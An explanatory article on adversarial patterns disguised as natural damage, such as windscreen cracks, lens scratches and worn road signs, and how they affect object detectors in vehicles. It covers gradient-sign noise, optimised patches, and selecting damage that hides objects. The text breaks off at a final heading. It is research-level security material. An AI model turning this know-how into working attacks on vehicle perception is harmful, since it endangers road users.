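# Adversarial patterns that look like natural damage, such as cracked glass, and their effect on object detectors

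## How object detectors work and how they are attacked

An object detector is a model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems, robots and surveillance cameras rely on object detectors. Windscreens crack, lenses collect scratches and dirt, road signs rust and lane paint wears away, and this wear can make a detector miss or misplace an object. An attacker can also make or choose a visible pattern that misleads the detector but could pass for ordinary wear, dirt or breakage.

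Damage-like patterns are a form of adversarial example, an input chosen or altered to make a model get it wrong. Most research on adversarial examples has concerned digital changes to image files. Work on physical objects is scarcer, though *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) surveys 94 physical attacks on tasks ranging from face recognition to depth estimation.

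### From a street image to a list of boxes

YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a family of fast detectors that predict all boxes in one pass over the image. A recent version typically scales the image to 640 by 640 pixels first. The network then makes one prediction for each cell of three grids laid over the image, a fine one of 80 by 80 cells for small objects and coarser ones of 40 by 40 and 20 by 20. This gives 8,400 candidate boxes, the figure in the documentation of Ultralytics, which develops several widely used YOLO versions. Each candidate consists of four numbers for the position and size of the box and one score for every class. A model trained on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes, therefore outputs about 700,000 numbers per image.

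Nearly all of these candidates cover road, sky or wall and have scores close to zero, but several neighbouring cells produce candidates for the car. Two filters turn this raw output into a usable list.

The first is the confidence threshold. The software takes each candidate's highest class score as its confidence and discards candidates below a set value, which is 0.25 by default in Ultralytics' software. If the best box on the car has a confidence of 0.75, the software keeps it. If something in the view lowers that confidence to 0.20, and the weaker boxes around it also fall below the threshold, the software discards every box on the car. The network may still have put a box in the right place with "car" as its most likely class, but systems that act on the detector's output, such as the brakes, receive no detection of the car.

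The second filter, non-maximum suppression (NMS), removes duplicate boxes. The software keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes boxes of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the next remaining box. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

*A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022) describes a general scheme in which each candidate detection has a box, a separate "objectness" score for the probability that the box contains any object, and a set of class probabilities. Ultralytics dropped the separate objectness score in YOLOv8, released in January 2023. An attack that hides objects by suppressing objectness therefore has to target the class scores in newer models.

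YOLO26, released in January 2026, is the current Ultralytics version. As of November 2026, the company recommended it and the older YOLO11 for production use and had previewed a successor, YOLO27, but had not released the model or set a launch date. YOLO26 has two output stages, or heads. One produces many candidates per object and needs NMS to remove duplicates. The other is trained to produce a single box per object, with at most 300 boxes per image, and needs no NMS. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presented the NMS-free head as the default, but a later software release made the head with NMS the default. The head with NMS scores 0.6 to 0.8 points higher on COCO. Both heads apply a confidence threshold, so a pattern that lowers confidence can hide a car from either. The NMS-free head has no duplicate-removal step for a pattern to interfere with.

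Faster R-CNN, the best-known two-stage detector, first proposes regions that might contain an object, then classifies each region and refines its box. This takes time, so robots and vehicles tend to use one-stage models such as YOLO. DETR and its successors use a transformer, a network design that relates all parts of the image to one another. They directly output a fixed number of predictions, some of which may be empty, and don't need NMS. A pattern that defeats one of these designs may not work against the others.

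### Scoring a detector

An evaluator decides whether a predicted box is correct by comparing it with a box that a person has drawn. If a car's true box measures 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but sits 25 pixels too far to the right, the two share 75 × 100 = 7,500 square pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 7,500 = 12,500 square pixels. Their intersection over union (IoU) is therefore 7,500/12,500 = 0.6, so the predicted box counts as correct if the evaluator requires an IoU of at least 0.5, but as an error if the minimum is 0.75.

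Average precision (AP) combines missed objects and false detections into one score per class. It is calculated from precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector found. The evaluator ranks the boxes by confidence and works down the list, recording precision and recall after each box. In an invented test with four cars, A to D, the detector finds A, B and C, misses D and mistakes a shadow for a car. Its box on car C sits 25 pixels too far to the right.

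| Box | Confidence | Correct at IoU 0.5 | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 0.90 | yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| Car B | 0.75 | yes | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| Shadow | 0.60 | no | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| Car C | 0.50 | yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |

AP is the best precision the detector reaches at each recall level or higher, averaged over the levels. In this case it is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or 0.69, where the zero is for the car the detector never found. If the evaluator requires an IoU of at least 0.75, the box on car C becomes a false detection and AP drops to 0.50. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. The version usually used on COCO also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. On this measure, YOLO26 scores between 40.9 and 57.5 out of 100, depending on model size.

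Average precision (AP) can understate an attack. Suppose a pattern lowers the confidence of car B from 0.75 to 0.20. Evaluators usually include boxes with very low confidence when they compute AP, so the box on car B only moves to the bottom of the ranking, and AP falls from 0.69 to 0.63. But a deployed detector with a confidence threshold of 0.25 misses the car. The target loss rate, which is the share of objects detected in the clean view that are missed in the attacked view, is then one in three.

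Attack success rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies measure the same thing. The term usually means the share of attempts in which the model makes the error the attacker wants. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that runs 23 physical attacks against 48 detectors in a driving simulator, instead defines it as the relative drop in a score, or one minus the ratio of the attacked score to the clean score. Applied to AP in the four-car test, this formula gives a success rate of 9%, although the detector in use misses a third of the cars it found before the attack. For physical attacks, Lian, Pan and colleagues favour a score based on recall, which emphasises missed objects.

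### The errors an attack can cause

An attack on a detector can aim to cause several kinds of error. In traffic, the one that has received the most attention is the missed object, as when a pedestrian or a stop sign gets no box. An attack can also create boxes where there is no object, which might make a vehicle brake for no reason. Wu and colleagues call these vanishing and fabrication attacks, and show that the same procedure can produce both. It computes one quantity from the confidence and class scores of all candidates, then lowers it to remove boxes or raises it to fill the image with false ones. A variant of the formula favours small boxes, which are less likely to overlap, so more of them should remain after NMS.

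A third possibility is that the detector puts the box in the right place but assigns the wrong class, such as labelling a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Scoring counts this as two errors, a missed object in one class and a false detection in the other.

Finally, a detector may identify the class correctly but get the object's position wrong. The scoring counts a shifted box as correct if its IoU is high enough, but the error may still matter to a vehicle. A system that estimates distance from a car's apparent height will place the car 25% too far away if its box is 80 pixels tall instead of 100. The IoU of that box with the true one can still be 0.8, enough to pass even the stricter requirement above. Models that estimate depth directly from the image, without using boxes, can also make distance errors.

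Much of the early work on adversarial examples was done on image classifiers, which only name what is in an image, so the attacker has a single answer to change. A detector also has to find the object, and it makes thousands of overlapping predictions in doing so. To hide a car, an attacker has to push every prediction that covers it below the threshold, because one above the threshold is enough for a detection. This makes a detector harder to fool than a classifier, but it is easier to fool in another respect. A simple classifier always gives some answer, so the attacker must make a wrong class outscore the right one. A detector may return nothing, so the attacker only has to lower the score of the right class. Because of these differences, a high success rate against a classifier is weak evidence about a detector, even when both are tested on the same road sign.

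### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals, especially its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Training adjusts the weights step by step so that the model makes fewer errors on given images. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image, using the same kind of calculation to efficiently find which changes would increase the error most. Anyone can do this with a detector whose weights are public, such as a released YOLO model.

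In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals and can only submit images and observe the output, which sometimes includes confidence scores. The attacker can try many patterns and keep those that work best, or use the outputs to train a substitute model and run a white-box attack on it.

The second option depends on transfer, the effect of a pattern on a model it was not optimised against. Adversarial examples often transfer to some degree, even between models of different design, because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. Guesmi and colleagues class such attacks separately as "grey-box", while others count them as black-box. Whether a pattern transfers is often the central question for physical attacks on commercial cameras, because outsiders rarely know which model a vehicle runs. A pattern that defeats an older model may also fail against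 a newer one. The newest YOLO version in the benchmark of Lian and colleagues is YOLOv8, which is three years older than YOLO26, so patterns that defeat it would need to be tested again on YOLO26.

Attacks can also be untargeted, where any error counts as success, or targeted, where the model must give a particular wrong answer. Making the pattern look like accidental damage limits the attacker's choices, so a specific wrong answer is harder to cause than a missed object.

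### Where a pattern can sit

A physical pattern has to lie somewhere between the object and the camera's sensor, and its place determines what it can affect.

Most published attacks put the adversarial pattern on the object itself. All 23 attacks in Lian and colleagues' benchmark target a vehicle, a person or a traffic sign, for instance through a new surface texture or a sticker. The pattern moves with the object and can affect every camera that has it in view. In the camera image, the pattern shrinks with distance and changes shape when the camera moves to the side.

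A pattern can also be placed elsewhere in the scene, such as on the road surface or on a wall behind the object. Wu and colleagues describe earlier attacks that fooled classifiers with light from a projector or with shadows, without touching the object.

The remaining places for a pattern are on the camera's side of the scene, either on a sheet of glass in front of the camera, such as a windscreen or protective cover, or on the lens itself. The glass can crack, and the lens can carry scratches, dirt, drops or a small sticker. A pattern in either place affects only that camera, but it can interfere with the detection of any object that passes behind it. It keeps roughly the same position and size in the image while the scene changes, so an attacker cannot tailor it to one view. The digital counterpart is a universal perturbation, a single change computed over many images so that it works on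 most of them. Wu and colleagues applied one using a small computer between a USB camera and the machine that ran the detector, so their attack could set the value of each pixel. A mark on glass or a lens gives much coarser control because it is too close to the camera to be in sharp focus and appears in the image as a blur, a dark patch or a streak of stray light.

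## Pixel-wide digital noise compared with patterns in the physical world

Adversarial examples became widely known through digital images in which changes to every pixel, too small for a person to see, made a classifier name the wrong object. A crack in a windscreen or a stain on a road sign leaves most of the image's pixels unchanged but alters the rest visibly. Faint noise and visible patterns also stop working as attacks under different conditions, so results on noise are weak evidence of how patterns that look like damage affect object detectors.

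### Noise with a limit on every pixel

A colour image has three numbers for each pixel, which software usually scales from 0 to 1. Pixel-wide noise adds a small positive or negative amount ηᵢ to each value xᵢ, changing it by no more than a fixed limit ε. A common limit is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how to compute such noise in one step. Let J be the cost, a number that rises as the model's output gets worse. The gradient of J with respect to the image has one entry gᵢ for each pixel value, which tells the attacker how fast the cost rises as that value increases. For small changes, the new cost is approximately

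J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

Each term contains only one pixel value, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. Where gᵢ is positive, the best allowed change is +ε, and where it is negative, the best change is −ε. The result is the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(g)

To hide an object from a detector, the attacker replaces J with the confidence of the boxes on that object and steps in the opposite direction. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and trim any change that exceeds ε.

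Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store, to change the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. On small images of handwritten digits, they used a much looser limit of 0.25, and a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" explains the effect of small pixel noise with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products to get a score. Adding noise ηᵢ to each value changes the score by w₁η₁ + … + wₙηₙ. If the attacker gives every ηᵢ the maximum allowed size ε and the same sign as its weight, every product is positive and the score rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. The total therefore grows with n even though ε stays fixed. A color image of 640 by 640 pixels has 1,228,800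 values, so noise of 8/255 can move the score by about 38,600m. To get the same shift from fewer values, the attacker would have to change about 38,600 values of average weight by their full range, each in the direction that raises the score.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, because about half of its changes raise the score and the rest lower it. If all weights are of similar size, the net shift is typically about 35m, less than a thousandth of the optimised shift. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way, and took the success of such a crude one-step attack as evidence.

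### Injecting noise between camera and detector

To use this noise on a running camera, an attacker has to change the image data after the sensor records it, as Wu and colleagues did with a small computer behind a USB camera. In live video, noise computed for one frame may not work on the next, so one of their methods carried the noise over to each new frame and updated it with a single step. This ran at about 12 frames per second on a desktop graphics card, fast enough for their driving videos, which ran at 10.

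Wu and colleagues' other solution was a universal perturbation. They optimised it on video from one map of a driving simulator to flood a YOLO detector's output with false boxes, then tested it on six other maps. The detector reported an average of 346 boxes per frame on the original map and between 25 and 100 on the others. The noise therefore worked in scenes it had not been optimised for, but much less strongly. Wu and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on real hardware but did not measure its success there.

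### A physical pattern as a masked overlay

A physical attacker changes the scene, or the glass in front of the camera, and the camera turns that change into pixel values. A simple formula for the resulting image is

x′ = (1 − α) · x + α · T(δ)

Here x is the clean image, δ is the pattern, and T is the transformation that scales, tilts, blurs and lights the pattern as the camera would record it. The mask α is 1 at pixels where the pattern hides the scene, 0 where there is no pattern, and between 0 and 1 where both show through, as with a translucent sticker on a lens. The pattern can change only pixels where α is above 0, but no limit ε applies to those changes, so it can turn a white pixel black.

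*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) uses this form for printed decals on the roofs and cargo beds of vehicles filmed from above. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar form that adds the masked pattern to the image instead of blending the two. As a car drives, T keeps changing for a pattern on a road sign but hardly changes for a crack in the windscreen.

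A pattern optimised for one photograph may fail as soon as the camera moves. Expectation over transformation addresses this by optimising the average result over many views. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) adapted the method from classifiers to detectors. In each round, the software overlays the pattern on a random background with a random transformation, such as a new distance, angle or brightness. It then runs the detector and calculates how to change the pattern so that the attack works better in that view. Over many rounds, these changes produce a pattern that works well on average.

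Suppose one pattern lowers a detector's confidence score for a car to 0.05 from the front but only to 0.60 from the side, while another lowers it to 0.20 from both. An attacker who optimises for the front view alone would choose the first pattern. The second has a lower average score across both views, 0.20 compared with 0.33, and keeps the score below a threshold of 0.25 from either direction.

The method covers only the conditions the attacker simulates. Eykholt and colleagues found that their early patterns failed when the stop sign moved to another part of the image, so they added random positions and rotations to the optimisation. Chen and colleagues did not simulate the distortion caused by a steep viewing angle, and their signs worked poorly at the steepest angle they tested.

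Printers also can't reproduce every colour that a screen can show, which limits printed patterns. Attackers usually penalise colours outside a printable set, but they tend to take that set from a standard list. Shrestha and colleagues instead printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours. The median difference between the requested and printed colours was 14.4 units, on a scale where a difference of about 1 is barely visible, and the printed colours were 46% less saturated on average.

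This loss did not always weaken the attack. Shrestha and colleagues also tested segmentation models, which assign a class to each pixel instead of drawing boxes. Patches restricted to the measured colours were stronger than patches with an idealised palette against three of six standard segmentation models, and weaker against two of four detectors. They could not explain the difference, and neither the number of colours nor their saturation accounted for it.

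### The two compared on one image

The Euclidean size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values. For noise of 8/255 on every value of a 640 by 640 image, this is (8/255) × √1,228,800, or about 35. A pattern on 3% of the pixels covers 12,288 pixels, or 36,864 values. If its root-mean-square change is 0.4, its size is 0.4 × √36,864, or about 77. By this measure the pattern is more than twice as large as the noise, although it leaves 97% of the image unchanged.

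The table also shows how much each change could shift the linear model's output, where m is again the average size of a weight. The pattern is assumed to change each value it covers by exactly 0.4.

| | Noise of 8/255 everywhere | Pattern on 3% of the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed | 1,228,800 | 36,864 |
| Change to each value | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| Euclidean size | 35 | 77 |
| Typical shift in score, random signs | 35m | 77m |
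| Largest shift in score, optimised signs | 38,600m | 14,700m |

Optimised noise changes the detector's score more than an optimised damage-like pattern does, because it can use every weight in the model. Random noise has very little effect, but a random damage-like pattern has some, and real damage may also cover part of the object. Ordinary damage can therefore cause errors without an attacker, so a test of a damage-like pattern needs a control that uses random, unoptimised damage of the same kind and size.

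To add digital noise, an attacker has to get into the computer or its connection to the camera, and anyone who can do that might replace the whole image instead. An attacker using a physical pattern only has to reach the sign, the road or the outside of the windscreen, but people can see the pattern, and making it fainter can make it less effective. Chen and colleagues made a strong and a fainter version of each of their stop signs. For one design, the detector reported a person in 87% of indoor photographs of the strong version and 13% of those of the fainter one.

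Resizing an image can also destroy the effect of faint noise. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) hid stop signs from Faster R-CNN in all ten test images by adding faint noise fitted to each image. When they halved the resolution and scaled the images back up, the detector found all ten signs again. The same resizing had little effect on large patterns optimised over many views. For one of these patterns, detections rose only from 1 to 8 out of 110. The researchers hypothesise that faint noise works by adding up tiny numerical effects, which any resampling disturbs, while an obvious pattern works through features that the network recognises.

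Printing and photographing an image resamples it too, and changes its colours. Some noise survives this. Eykholt and colleagues cite an experiment by Kurakin and colleagues in which a significant portion of printed and photographed adversarial images still fooled a classifier, but the camera's distance and angle did not vary.

Physical patterns lose fine detail with distance because several of their colours fall within one camera pixel and blend. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, therefore built patches from coarse blocks of uniform colour. In the simulated aerial images of Shrestha and colleagues, one decal had a 69% success rate against a segmentation model at heights of 19 to 30 metres, but only 4% at 50 to 63 metres.

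Both digital and physical attacks lose much of their effect when one pattern is reused across frames. On 24 aerial images, Shrestha and colleagues compared patches fitted to each image with a single patch for all vehicles and views. When pixel values could be chosen freely, the fitted patches succeeded on every image and the shared patch on 58%. The fitted patches also erased 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area they covered, compared with 6.5% for the shared one. Results from patches fitted to a single image are therefore little evidence of how well stickers or cracks would work.

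### Fewer free choices in a crack or scratch

The noise attacker in the example above controls 1,228,800 numbers. A patch covering 3% of the pixels, with no other restrictions, reduces that to 36,864, and requiring the pattern to be printable or plausible reduces it further. Shrestha and colleagues compared an unrestricted decal, which had 196,608 free values, with one that had to have coarse detail, smooth areas, a limited palette and the look of a given design. The restricted decal had only 378 free values, and the success rate against a segmentation model fell from 4.2% to 0.1%.

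Bagley and colleagues tested patches with different numbers of uniformly coloured regions against YOLOv2. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 regions were ineffective, and using more than that brought no further gain. The threshold may well differ for other detectors. Other factors matter besides the number of free values. Shrestha and colleagues tested two decals against the same segmentation model, and the larger one, with 1,386 free values, succeeded in 13% of cases, more than the smaller one with 196,608. Other settings differed between those two runs, but area probably explains much of the gap.

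A crack or scratch gives an attacker even fewer choices. The attacker can influence roughly where it starts, which way it runs and how it branches, but its brightness depends on the glass and the light. One published model of a lens scratch has only four parameters. A learned model of sign damage allows more variety but excludes most patterns that an unrestricted patch could contain.

The linear model gives a rough estimate of how much weaker an attack becomes when it has to look like a crack. Suppose a crack covers 3% of the pixels and brightens every value there by 0.4. Wherever the crack runs, some of these changes raise the score and others lower it, and the attacker can't reverse the ones that work against the attack. If the weights have random signs, the net shift is typically about 77m. The best of 1,000 random cracks would reach about 250m, compared with 14,700m for a pattern of the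 same area and strength in which the attacker can choose whether to raise or lower each value. A real crack may do better than this, because neighbouring pixels are not independent and detectors respond strongly to lines and edges. Even so, an attacker limited to plausible damage should expect a weaker effect that holds over fewer views.

An effective pattern is easier to find when it has few parameters. An attacker can test many settings of a four-parameter scratch using only the detector's output, whereas a search over tens of thousands of pixel values usually requires gradients or a very large number of queries. A crack is also coarse enough that it may remain when the image loses some detail.

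### The stop-sign dispute of 2017 and 2018

In the summer of 2017, researchers disagreed about whether physical adversarial examples posed any danger to vehicles. Lu, Sibai, Fabry and Forsyth reported that adversarial stop signs had little effect on a detector in outdoor video. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues presented posters and stickers that made road-sign classifiers misread a stop sign from various distances and angles.

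The Illinois group then ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos from Evtimov and colleagues. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Evtimov and colleagues had cropped each sign from the video and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it. The Illinois group argued that a close crop removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the pattern always reached the classifier in nearly the same form. A detector has to find the sign first, and its boxes are never exactly centred, so a pattern would have to work at many offsets and scales to fool it. The group wrote that "there is currently no evidence that such patterns exist."

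That changed within two months, when three of the four Illinois researchers published signs in December 2017 that fooled Faster R-CNN and, less often, YOLO. These large patterns, which survived resampling, worked almost every time in digitally altered video but much less often when printed. Lu and colleagues filmed three printed signs, each near a real stop sign. The detector found the first printed sign in 65% of frames and the real sign beside it in 58%, and the second in 43% and its real neighbor in 48%. Only the third and most extreme pattern made a clear difference, with 37% for the printed sign and 74% for the real one. The real signs were smaller than the printed ones, which makes the comparison less exact. Patterns confined to a small region of the sign mostly failed even in digital tests.

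The group behind the original stickers also responded in December 2017 with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, which reported signs and stickers that fooled YOLO. Chen and colleagues objected that the note gave no algorithm and came with only a short-range indoor video. In the full paper, published in 2018, Eykholt and colleagues reported outdoor tests in which YOLOv2 missed a stop sign covered by a full-size adversarial poster in 72.5% of video frames and a real sign with two rectangular stickers in 63.5%. Faster R-CNN, for which they had not optimised the patterns, missed the signs in 40.2% and 18.9% of frames, respectively. They gave no matching figures for an unaltered sign, so some of these misses may have had other causes.

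In a better-controlled test, Chen and colleagues placed each of three printed adversarial signs next to a real stop sign in a car park and filmed both from a slowly approaching car. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame. It recognised one printed design as a stop sign in only 1 of 405 frames and never recognised the other two, which were filmed for 445 and 367 frames. This showed that a printed pattern could defeat a standard detector throughout a car's approach. But the attack was white-box and transferred poorly. When seven other detectors were tested on 15 photographs of the third design, each found a stop sign in at least 12.

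The October paper had claimed only that evidence was missing, and by mid-2018 that evidence had appeared. Its argument that a detector is much harder to fool than a classifier held up better. The signs that fooled detectors carried large, conspicuous patterns, and none could have passed for a sign with ordinary wear.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers compare an optimised patch with a plain or random patch of the same size. Bagley and colleagues tested patches on people, while Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, tested patches on all detected objects in two standard image datasets. The table shows digital results on a scale of 0 to 100. The figures from Zhu and colleagues are AP on COCO, averaged over all classes. Bagley and colleagues counted the detector's output on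 clean images as correct, so their score without a patch is 100 by definition.

| Work | Detector | Optimised for this detector? | Plain or random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagley and colleagues | YOLOv2 | yes | 92 | 16 |
| Bagley and colleagues | DETR | no | 78 | 51 |
| Bagley and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | no | 95 | 71 |
| Bagley and colleagues | YOLOv5x | no | 88 | 78 |
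| Zhu and colleagues | YOLOv5 | yes | 54–60 | 24 |
| Zhu and colleagues | SSD | no | 52–57 | 32 |

Optimisation matters in these tests, but less against detectors that the attacker did not optimise for. Zhu and colleagues optimised one patch against two detectors at once, which may be why it kept more of its effect on SSD, an older one-stage detector.

There is less evidence from physical tests. Zhu and colleagues show pictures of successful printed patches but give no success rates. Bagley and colleagues displayed their patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures, at various angles and distances of 2 to 9 metres. The patches usually lowered the detector's confidence, though erratically. When real people carried them, they failed in most of the positions and rotations tried. The physical results against detectors other than YOLOv2 were too weak to report. *Towards Powerful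 and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a more favourable result from a test in which a pedestrian was filmed from an approaching car. The detector found the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.9 when they had a blank sheet of A4 paper on their chest, but found nobody when they had a printed patch there. The paper describes this as a simple test whose conditions could not be strictly controlled.

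Attackers without access to the model have also made progress. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) presents an attack that uses the detector's responses to choose a patch's content and position. It reached a suppression rate of 77.5% with a median patch area of 8.3%. But it fits a new patch to each case, which is impossible with a crack or a printed sticker.

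Shrestha and colleagues worked under the constraints closest to those on a damage-like pattern, and their results against detectors are the weakest. Across four detectors, their optimised decals hid 3% to 7% of vehicles, but an unoptimised decal of the same size already hid 1% to 5%. Optimisation added at most 2.6 percentage points. In a physical test with printed decals on model cars, none of the 21 attempts within the intended range of heights succeeded, though with so few attempts the true success rate could be as high as 13%.

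The newest YOLO model in that study was YOLOv8n, and neither Bagley and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tested a version newer than YOLOv5. None of the three studies tested YOLO11 or YOLO26. Bagley and colleagues' patch had already lost most of its effect between YOLOv2 and the largest YOLOv5 model.

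## When damage counts as an attack

*Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras* (Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari) classes cracked glass in front of a camera as a black-box adversarial attack, although such cracks are "not artificially crafted to exploit specific model vulnerabilities". *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also uses the word "adversarial", but for road-sign damage that an algorithm found by searching for images that fool a classifier. A stone on a motorway can crack a windscreen by chance, whereas somebody has to set up and run such a search. The risk from chance damage depends on how often it occurs and how much harm it does on average, while the risk from an attacker depends on the worst damage the attacker can find and produce.

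### Accidental, selected and crafted damage

Accidental damage occurs without any intent to mislead a model. Selected damage is what someone picks from many realistic candidates because it misleads a model. Crafted damage is a pattern that someone optimises to mislead a model and designs to look like damage. These definitions depend on how a pattern came about, which an image may not reveal.

If a lorry throws up a stone that chips a windscreen, and the detector behind the glass then misses a cyclist, the damage is accidental, however serious the outcome. It would still be accidental if a vandal had thrown the stone without thinking of the camera, because the definition concerns intent to mislead a model, not intent to break glass. Damage by a saboteur who cracks the glass hoping to obscure the camera's view fits none of the three definitions. The act is deliberate, but the pattern is as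 random as that of a stone chip, so the detector should fail about as often as it does with accidental damage of the same severity.

If an engineer simulates 200 cracks, tests a detector with each and keeps the one that makes it miss the most cyclists, that crack is selected damage. Nobody designed it, and it may look no different from the other 199. It counts as selected whether the engineer works for the carmaker or for an attacker.

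A scratch placed by an optimiser is crafted damage, even if every scratch the optimiser can produce looks real, because the optimiser uses the detector's responses to decide where to put the next scratch. A program that only tested a list of scratches drawn up in advance and kept those that most disrupted the detector would produce selected damage.

The search that Irshad and colleagues used lies near this boundary. At each step, it generates 30 damaged versions of a sign and keeps the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the right answer. It then generates 30 more by varying that version, with larger changes allowed. Each step is a selection, but it shapes the next set of candidates, so the final image is closer to crafted damage. Irshad and colleagues define natural damage as wear from causes such as sunlight, rain and dust, but they judge their images by how closely they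 resemble real damaged signs, so an image can pass even if no real sign has weathered that way.

The kind of damage that a printed crack sticker represents depends on how its pattern was chosen, not on how it looks. If someone copied the pattern from a photograph of an ordinary crack and never tried it on a detector, the sticker only imitates accidental damage. It is selected damage if it copies the worst of 200 simulated cracks, and crafted damage if an optimiser produced its lines.

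### The argument from accident to attack

If natural damage sometimes hides a cyclist, it doesn't follow that an attacker could hide one on purpose. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Some natural damage makes a detector miss objects.
2. An attacker can find damage that does this.
3. The attacker can reproduce that damage on a real lens, window, sign or road.
4. People who see the result will take it for wear.

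To show that natural damage causes misses, a researcher needs real damage, a real camera and a comparison with a clean view. Prabhakar and colleagues placed a camera next to a coin-sized windscreen crack and ran YOLOv8 on the video. The detector missed a vehicle in one frame and reported one that wasn't there in another. Such examples show that misses can happen, but estimating how often would require a representative sample of the damage that vehicles pick up on the road. Some cracks may even improve detection. Average precision for pedestrians rose when Prabhakar and colleagues laid photographs of real cracks over a set of driving images.

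To find harmful damage, an attacker needs a source of realistic candidates and a model to test them on. Irshad and colleagues showed that a search can succeed using only a model's confidence scores, but they attacked sign classifiers, not detectors. To demonstrate an attack on a vehicle, researchers would have to show that the damage also works in views not used in the search and, if the attacker does not know which detector the vehicle runs, that it transfers to other models.

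To show that a digital damage pattern can be reproduced, someone must produce it several times on the real material and test whether the copies still cause misses. Irshad and colleagues printed a speed-limit sign with the damage already in the picture, and photographs of the print misled the classifier. This shows that a printer can reproduce the look of damage well enough, but not that anyone could make an existing sign rust or peel in the chosen pattern. The evidence for glass is weaker still, because Prabhakar and colleagues applied their simulated cracks only to images. They describe the point, force and angle of an impact as potentially random, and note that once a crack has started, it grows abruptly without more load. Both observations suggest that a chosen crack would be hard to produce, though neither rules it out.

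The last premise is that people will not find the damage suspicious. In ratings of pictures on a screen, the signs made by Irshad and colleagues scored somewhat below real ones. Such ratings are a reasonable start, but a stronger test would show the damaged object to the drivers, mechanics or road inspectors who would normally see it, and record whether they became suspicious. Even a pattern that passes for wear may not last, because a driver who thinks a crack is ordinary may still have the windscreen replaced.

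All four premises also have to hold for the same pattern. In Irshad and colleagues' experiments, heavier damage fooled the classifier more often but made the sign look less like the original. They set the maximum strength so that the attack succeeded about 98% of the time, without basing it on what people would find plausible. An attacker limited to plausible wear might succeed less often.

### How much an attacker gains by choosing

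Suppose, as an invented figure, that a random crack hides a given object 2% of the time. A single crack then fails to hide it with probability 0.98, and 200 independent cracks all fail with probability 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. The chance that at least one of them hides the object is therefore

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

The table shows how this chance grows with the number of candidates, and what happens if a random crack is only a quarter as likely to succeed.

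| Independent candidates | Each succeeds 2% of the time | Each succeeds 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 50 | 64% | 22% |
| 200 | 98% | 63% |

Damage that rarely causes a detector to miss an object by chance can still be dangerous when an attacker chooses the pattern, since running 200 trials in a simulation takes very little effort.

But the calculation covers only one view. Suppose all cracks are equally harmful, and each hides the object in a random 2% of views. About four of the 200 will succeed in the view the attacker tests, but in the next view those four will do no better than the rest. The attacker gains a lasting advantage only if some cracks are more harmful than others across many views. A study of selected damage should therefore choose the damage on one set of images and measure its effect on another.

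The attacker's chance of success also depends on whether the simulated crack can be reproduced in real glass. The 98% is only the chance of finding a suitable crack on the computer. If a physical copy keeps the effect half of the time, the overall chance falls to about 49%. If real glass cannot be broken to a chosen pattern, striking the windscreen produces a new random crack, and the chance is 2% again, however many cracks the attacker simulated.

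An attacker could break 200 real panes and keep the one that most disrupts the detector, which avoids having to reproduce a chosen crack pattern in glass. This is conceivable for a small cover glass that the attacker can swap, but hardly for the windscreen of someone else's car. The attacker could also print a chosen pattern on a sticker, but the sticker has to pass for a crack at close range.

### Why a test needs random damage as a control

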